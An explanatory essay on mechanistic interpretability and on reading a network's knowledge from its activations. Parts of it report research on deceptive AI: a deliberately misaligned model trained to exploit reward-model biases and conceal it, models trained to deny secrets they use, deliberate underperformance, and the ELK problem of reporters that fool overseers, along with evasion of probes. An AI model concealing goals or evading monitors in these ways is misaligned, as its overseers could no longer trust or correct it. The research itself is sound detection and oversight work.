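Researchers can just as easily dismiss a part too soon. Someone who studied mutation A in a bacterium without B would measure a benefit of 2% and might reasonably consider it unimportant. The mutations that prepared the ancient receptor for its new function would look even less important, because they didn't improve that function until other changes occurred.

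## Breaking a network into parts and tracing its computation

Biologists find out what a stretch of DNA does by deleting or replacing it and seeing how the organism changes. Researchers can do the same to a neural network far more easily, because they can change any number in it, run it again and put the number back. They can therefore judge an explanation of the network by whether it predicts the effects of such changes, ideally before anyone has made them.

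### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations so far of how a network computes. The network is a tiny one-layer transformer trained only to add two numbers modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right. It places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues later compared this method with taking midpoints.

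Each circle has a frequency k, which sets the angle between one number and the next:

w = 360° × k / 113

The network converts an input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Its attention and neurons combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the circles

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest possible score on every circle. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

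For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, adding one to a number turns it by 44.6°. That puts 100 at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°, and the sum of the angles, 210.3°, is the position of 37. But 45 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. On the circle with k = 35, however, 45 is nearly opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

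Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network and measuring its loss. Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas based on one circle each | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
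| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

This evidence is about as strong as such evidence gets, because the network improves slightly when the components that should be irrelevant under the explanation are removed, and does worse than guessing when the essential ones are. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, so the explanation is not quite complete.

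The explanation also clarified grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies at many points during training. That measure started to improve long before accuracy on unseen sums did. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The jump came afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

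All this took a lot of manual work, even though the network did only one task. The mathematics behind that task is well known, which gives a researcher a good idea of what to look for, whereas nobody has a formula for what a language model does.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find a language model's features automatically. If a layer stores many features in overlapping directions, as the superposition account holds, its activations at any moment should be a sum of just a few of those directions. The autoencoder is a second network that searches for directions that make this true. Given the activations x, it computes

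z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list z with one value per feature. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its value and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term adds up the feature values and multiplies the sum by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to be meaningful. If λ were very large, the loss would be lowest with every feature at zero. Some newer versions drop the λ term and keep only the few largest feature values.

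*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer of the small open model Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of values in that layer. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Early successes included features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

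The reconstruction is never exact, so a model that runs on x̂ instead of x predicts text less well. More computing power reduces the error, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the error follows a power law, so each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the missing part can matter. They tried to detect users' requests for harmful help, including requests disguised with tricks that did not appear in the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, did this almost perfectly. A linear probe trained on x̂ did noticeably worse on disguised requests.

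Classifiers built from the autoencoder's features also did worse than the linear probe. A classifier using one feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the new disguises. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the team find flaws in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also find such flaws. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as one tool among others and cut back their research on improving them.

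### Plausible features in random networks

A more basic worry is that the features may not belong to the network at all. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on language models with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked words in other text really activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers scrambled the trained model's input so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Much of what the usual scores measure therefore seems to be structure in the text, which passes through even a random network.

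The two sets of features differed, though, in a way the ordinary score does not detect. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features so that they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well using features other than the ones they were made from.

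They then trained autoencoders on real models while forcing some of the autoencoders' parts to stay random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of making precise changes to the model's behavior, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal ones. This weakens the case for treating a successful edit as proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. However, one of the restrictions is weaker than it sounds. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, so those autoencoders could still learn a good deal.

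Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with concepts that a model represents along curves or surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, which represents years, temperatures and colours this way. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features, when ideally a few features would cover the whole curve together. Among the features for years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others tracked the decade.

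This helps explain why turning up one feature often fails to change a model's behaviour sensibly. Turning up the feature pushes the activations off the curve, as straight-line changes did in the mountain-car model. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the typical value for one day of the week to that for the next, the model's answers changed smoothly. They also recovered some of the curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The grouping also revealed a surface for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which they hadn't been looking for. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

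### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how one leads to another. To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a partial replacement for a language model at the AI company Anthropic. They left its attention in place and replaced its layers of neurons with features that are easier to interpret. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The replacement for layer ℓ is therefore

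ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(m → ℓ) a(m), summed over all layers m up to ℓ

where a(m) lists the values of the features at layer m, and W(m → ℓ) holds their contributions to layer ℓ. Training makes ŷ resemble the neurons' real output while keeping most features at zero.

For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that were easy for the original, so the figure for ordinary text might be higher. The gap is still large, and they close it separately for each prompt by adding correction terms and copying the original's attention patterns. The corrected version always gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that it works the same way, because nobody can interpret the corrections.

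With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's value multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows all of these contributions and can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, and researchers group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using 30 million features. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

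They labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. Most convincingly, when they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

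When writing a rhyming poem, the model had features active for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started a line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers could change the line's last word by altering these features at the line break, but making the same change at other points had no effect. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

These examples were selected because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The experiments are also coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and picked the layer where the change had the greatest effect. Some results were bound to agree with the graph because the procedure holds earlier layers at their altered values. The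 changes in the model's answers were not guaranteed to agree, so they provide most of the evidence for the graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. The graphs are therefore decent at predicting nearby effects but poor at predicting effects many layers away.

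Another large gap was that the graphs did not explain attention patterns. When the model chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified B as the correct answer, because that depended on where its attention went. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. Other groups have since built their own versions for open models such as Gemma and Qwen, according to the research site Neuronpedia.

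### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually raised the share of zeros during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When neurons have so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

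The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A program learned which parts of the network to keep and froze every other part at its average activation. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model equally good at predicting code.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuits work when the rest of the network is frozen, and disabling only their few parts badly damages performance.

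Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from this mechanism. In a very long nested list, the other text would lower the average, and an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. The complete model, not just the isolated circuit, made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on very long lists. Correctly predicting failures from an explanation is stronger evidence for it than showing that the circuit can do its task.

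The researchers chose the circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit has hundreds of connections to the rest of the network that play no part in the explanation, so it would have been hard to find without knowing the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation are still uninterpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time, without starting from a task, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be interpreted, far more than in dense models.

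Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable version of a leading model.

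Sparse models might help to explain dense ones. In an early experiment, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

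### Is full understanding possible?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the project is probably a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to something a person can hold in mind. If a short explanation existed, the model could presumably be much smaller. An explanation that left out rare cases would also miss many of the dangerous ones.

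Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One older method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drive a network's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random values. A study of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control what models do.

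A model's size is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything it does, but a weaker one against explanations of particular behaviours. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a line of trigonometry accounts for nearly all of its performance. But there may be no similarly short rule for recognising a pedestrian or a harmful request.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict when it will stop working, especially on future models that are very different from today's. Gao thinks researchers could measure progress by replacing a network's activations with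 values predicted from written explanations and seeing how much performance drops. He admits that every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, and that full understanding may be impossible.

A commenter replied that it almost certainly is. To be sure of the answer to even one question about a model, researchers would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Networks also compensate for damage to their own parts, which makes explanations less reliable in practice. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if researchers settle for a well-supported partial answer. Another commenter worried more about the alternatives, because training a model against any simple warning signal encourages it to hide what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

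Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, was also one of the Google DeepMind researchers who reported the disappointing results with autoencoders. The team doubts that a model has one true set of concepts. They argue that an approximate understanding could be enough to investigate a strange failure or detect deception, and that researchers should test their tools on such tasks against the best simple alternative. Such tests are a sensible way to choose a tool, and they exposed a weakness in autoencoders that years of reconstruction scores had not. But they can undervalue explanations. A linear probe may detect harmful requests very well without giving anyone a reason to expect it to detect requests disguised in a new way.

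The bracket circuit supports a position somewhere between Gao's and Nanda's. Gao and colleagues understood only a small part of one model, but well enough to predict two kinds of mistake, one of which also appeared in dense models that nobody had taken apart.

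## Finding out what a network knows from its activations

If a chatbot's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, we can use that difference to tell whether it has registered a request as harmful, without working out how it did so. Reading activations is much easier than tracing a circuit, but the result is also easier to misinterpret.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

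p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

comes out near 1 for examples that have some property and near 0 for the rest. The network itself doesn't change. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 0.82.

High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property. But the probe may be working out the property itself from other information the activations carry about the input. A probe for nouns, for example, could memorise which words are usually nouns.

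In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect when a probe succeeds by memorising words. They gave each word a random label, so that every "dog" might get 7 and every "run" 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network's activations shouldn't encode these labels, so the probe can only predict them by memorising which label goes with each word. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes did about as well as more flexible ones on parts of speech but much worse on random labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

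A probe can pass this check and still detect information that the network never uses. If a network sorts objects by shape but also represents their colour, a probe for colour could be perfectly accurate even though colour has no effect on the output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a résumé-screening model that may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

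To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction v (scaled to length 1),

h′ = h − (h·v)v

and see whether the model's decisions change. If they do, the model was probably using something along that direction. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because Fel and colleagues found that this kind of deletion can leave the concept behind in a nonlinear form. They also found that training a model against a probe's readings can make that probe unreliable, although a newly fitted linear probe usually recovers the concept.

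### Steering towards 512 concepts

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, which is called steering. In a February 2026 *Science* paper, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues described a fast method for finding directions to steer with. They looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert and fondness for particular places. To find "conspiracy theorist", they would compare activations from 100 prompts about conspiracies with those from 100 other prompts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

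Their preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), uses a predictor called a recursive feature machine, f, to tell the two groups apart at each layer. The researchers then take the slopes ∇f of its prediction at each of the n examples and compute

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the direction v in which a small change in the activations affects the prediction most, on average. The steering method replaces h with h + εv at most or all layers, using a positive ε to strengthen the concept and a negative one to weaken it.

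When researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards Isaac Newton and asked about Cam Newton, an American football player, its answer credited him with the *Principia*. Steering could also make a model translate Python programs into JavaScript. The researchers checked 15 translations that GPT-4o had given full marks, and 14 ran and passed at least five tests. Finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). The method worked on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, but the team could not test it on closed models such as Claude.

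The same approach can detect concepts. The table gives F1 scores for detection from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. F1 combines the share of true cases caught with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Content to detect | Best classifier on activations | Asking the same model | Asking GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.850 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Toxic | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
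| Dishonest | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

The first column shows the best of nine classifiers, which slightly inflates its scores, and the lead on dishonest content is tiny. Ordinary linear regression applied across all layers scored 0.825, 0.754 and 0.906. So most of the advantage seems to come from reading activations rather than from the new algorithm, although the algorithm did best at steering models to translate programs. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell", much as Polanyi said of people.

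Failing to find a concept in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the result can depend on which token's activations researchers use. Every prompt in these experiments ends with the same few formatting tokens, and researchers must choose among them. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found that one choice let them steer Llama-3.1-8B towards about 75% of the fears and another only about 10%, while the second choice was better for moods. The earlier method's fixed choice worked for 49.3% of the 512 concepts. Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on its attention to the words that introduced the concept, raised this to 78.2%, and two further changes raised it to about 95%.

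Some concepts may be present but hard to steer with a single direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a nonlinear probe can find but that steering doesn't affect, because the model's output step doesn't respond to the direction that separates the examples. Beaglehole and colleagues find it more surprising that steering works so often. There is no obvious reason why a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese should make a model translate between them, and they regard this as an open question.

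Steering may also be less useful than these examples suggest. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two Gemma models and found that prompting the model beat every steering method then available. Their benchmark came out shortly before the preprint, so it doesn't show how the newer method compares.

### Turning an activation into text

A probe can test only for properties that someone has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that starts from the activation and produces a description in ordinary language. It works as follows:

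1. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h inserted in place of one token. It writes a text z of a few short paragraphs.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, receives z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate, as small as possible on average.

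The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of an activation and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success by

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

which is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. An unprepared verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. That brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

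The method can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before any plausible cue appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

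They also tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it normally ends with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. Steering the model with the difference between the two activations worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

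### A test with a hidden motivation

For a harder test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that colleagues had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded only if it discovered the reason for the odd habits.

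Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using the method succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the method they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. The method's descriptions sometimes named the invented study.

This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed more than five times out of six, and the conditions were fairly favourable. The verbaliser and reconstructor started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already held traces of the documents. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well without the method, and adding it did not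 help.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. If the verbaliser wrote "dog" for every activation about baking, and the reconstructor turned "dog" back into an activation about baking, the reconstruction could be perfect. Starting from sensible summaries makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs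 and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A false statement can also help the reconstruction because it is close to the truth. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a related source that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

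Other experiments are less encouraging. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested a verbaliser that started with implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions from 0.08% to only 0.7%. When the verbaliser started with more sensible descriptions, training lowered the share from 21% to 7.6%. It is unclear whether this would happen in larger models.

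### Asking questions about an activation

Another approach is to train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for instance because a hidden instruction to the chatbot set the topic. They can then ask the oracle about exactly what interests them. But they can't train it directly on questions whose answers they don't know, so its answers to those questions depend on how well it generalises.

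Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by ten percentage points. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In one case, the model under study had deliberately given a poor answer about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle explained this with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An oracle can base a guess on the question itself. If someone asks whether a model has represented the user as Russian, "yes" may be a reasonable guess, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

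Fel and colleagues point out that a reader model's output may reflect its own knowledge rather than that of the model it is reading. Overly capable probes have the same problem, but it is worse here because the reader is a whole language model.

### Recovering planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for extracting secrets from models they had trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. A third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked. A smaller model, acting as auditor, had to guess each secret.

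The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which shows which words those activations already make likely. Giving the auditor these words, or the active features from a sparse autoencoder, usually improved its guesses. The same information from the original models, before they had learned the secrets, generally didn't help, which shows that the clues came from the secret and not just from the question. The one exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

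But a method that needs no access to activations worked better. The researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. With this method, or a similar one in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation, the auditor correctly guessed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. All the methods struggled with the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, although asking in another language helped.

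Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading activations did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations then. Their first attempt also overstated how well the activation methods worked. They had trained two of the models on very little besides the secret, which biased the activations towards it. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation removed much of these methods' advantage. Secrets that arise over long and varied training might be even harder to find.

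### When nobody can check the answer

In all these tests the researchers knew the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers what to do when nobody knows it. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the camera will show after each possible action. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may have to represent the theft to predict events correctly, but the predicted video will still show a diamond.

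People would like to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those:

| Reporter | How it answers | Diamond visible and present | Diamond stolen, camera fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Translates what the system represents about the vault | "Yes" | "No" |
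| Human simulator | Works out what a person watching the video would believe | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The training cases can't distinguish them, because people can't correctly label a theft that has fooled them. If such a theft gets into the training data with the label "yes", training even favours the human simulator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested each possible solution by looking for a conceivable case in which it would fail. One obvious solution is to give the people who label the examples more time, more cameras and help from other AI systems. They would then label more cases correctly, but a more capable system might still represent things they could not discover, and the reporter could learn to simulate people with those resources.

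Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the system's knowledge is simpler than simulating a person. But the system may represent the world very differently from people, perhaps with nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Translation could then be more complicated than a model of human beliefs. Penalising slow reporters has a similar flaw, because translating a very large and unfamiliar model of the world could take more computation than simulating a person. Requiring consistent answers to related questions would catch a reporter that gives contradictory answers, but a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent and wrong.

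These worst-case arguments show that training might produce a human simulator, but not that it usually would. A translator might often be easier to learn. Control tasks would not distinguish a translator from a human simulator, because what a person would believe is a real property that a network might well represent. Natural language autoencoders do not solve the problem either, even though their main stage of training avoids human labels. If an activation encodes both where the diamond is and what the guards believe, a description of either can improve the reconstruction, and a reader may not be able to tell which one the text describes.

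## Turning a network's knowledge into something people can use

In the diamond example, people have to rely on the reporter's output to learn what the system represents. They can avoid this by extracting the knowledge in a form that works without the network, such as a rule, an equation, a set of worked examples or a proof. They can then test the result directly, even if they never learn how the network produced it.

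### Rules

Engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. By the end of the 1980s, some researchers were trying to get rules from trained networks instead. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik used networks to recognise gene promoters in DNA sequences. They translated biologists' existing rules into a network's connections and weights, so that it gave the same answers as the rules, and then trained it on examples. Each unit started with a known meaning, and they assumed that training would not change these meanings much.

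Towell and Shavlik also assumed that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so a rule for a unit only has to state which combinations of inputs turn it on. A large unit has too many combinations to try them all, since 50 inputs have about 10¹⁵, so they treated inputs with similar weights as interchangeable.

In their example, a unit Z turns on when its total input exceeds 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6.1, and four others have weights of about 1.1. One large input plus all four small ones gives 10.5, which is not enough, while two large inputs alone give 12.2, which is. The small inputs never matter, so the unit reduces to a single rule:

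if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are on, then Z is on

Many units don't reduce so neatly, and the method then leaves weights and a threshold in the rule.

The extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on DNA not used in training. They also showed that training had discarded much of the biologists' original theory, which had classified only 50% of the promoter examples correctly. A program that revises rules directly, without a network, discarded the same parts. This suggests that the data conflict with those parts of the theory, which is useful for a biologist to know. But Towell and Shavlik judged for themselves whether the rules were understandable, and they admitted that the promoter rules were somewhat murky, though much clearer than the network's 3,000 connections. The method also works only on networks built from rules.

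Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree from a trained network without needing to interpret the network's weights. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. Ordinary methods of growing a tree run short of examples because each question divides them between its branches. After five even splits, only about 31 of 1,000 examples remain in each branch. TREPAN can always get more by generating new inputs that belong in the branch and using the network to label them.

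The usual measure of success for such methods is fidelity:

fidelity = (test inputs on which the rules and the network agree) / (all test inputs)

How often the rules agree with the network can differ a lot from how accurate they are. If the rules and the network each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but err on different questions, they disagree on 20% of them. That may not matter to someone who wants a good promoter detector, but someone who wants to predict what the network will do needs rules that reproduce its mistakes too.

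High fidelity can take an enormous number of rules. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on can be described by one rule of Towell and Shavlik's kind, but it takes 184,756 rules if each can only list inputs that must all be on. Numerical inputs can also require many rules. A rule such as "if x is between 0.2 and 0.3 and y is below 0.25, output yes" describes a box. Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network outputs yes whenever y is less than x. Ten boxes side by side can approximate this sloping boundary with 2.5% disagreement, but reducing that to 0.25% takes 100 boxes. Networks with more inputs or more complicated boundaries can need far more.

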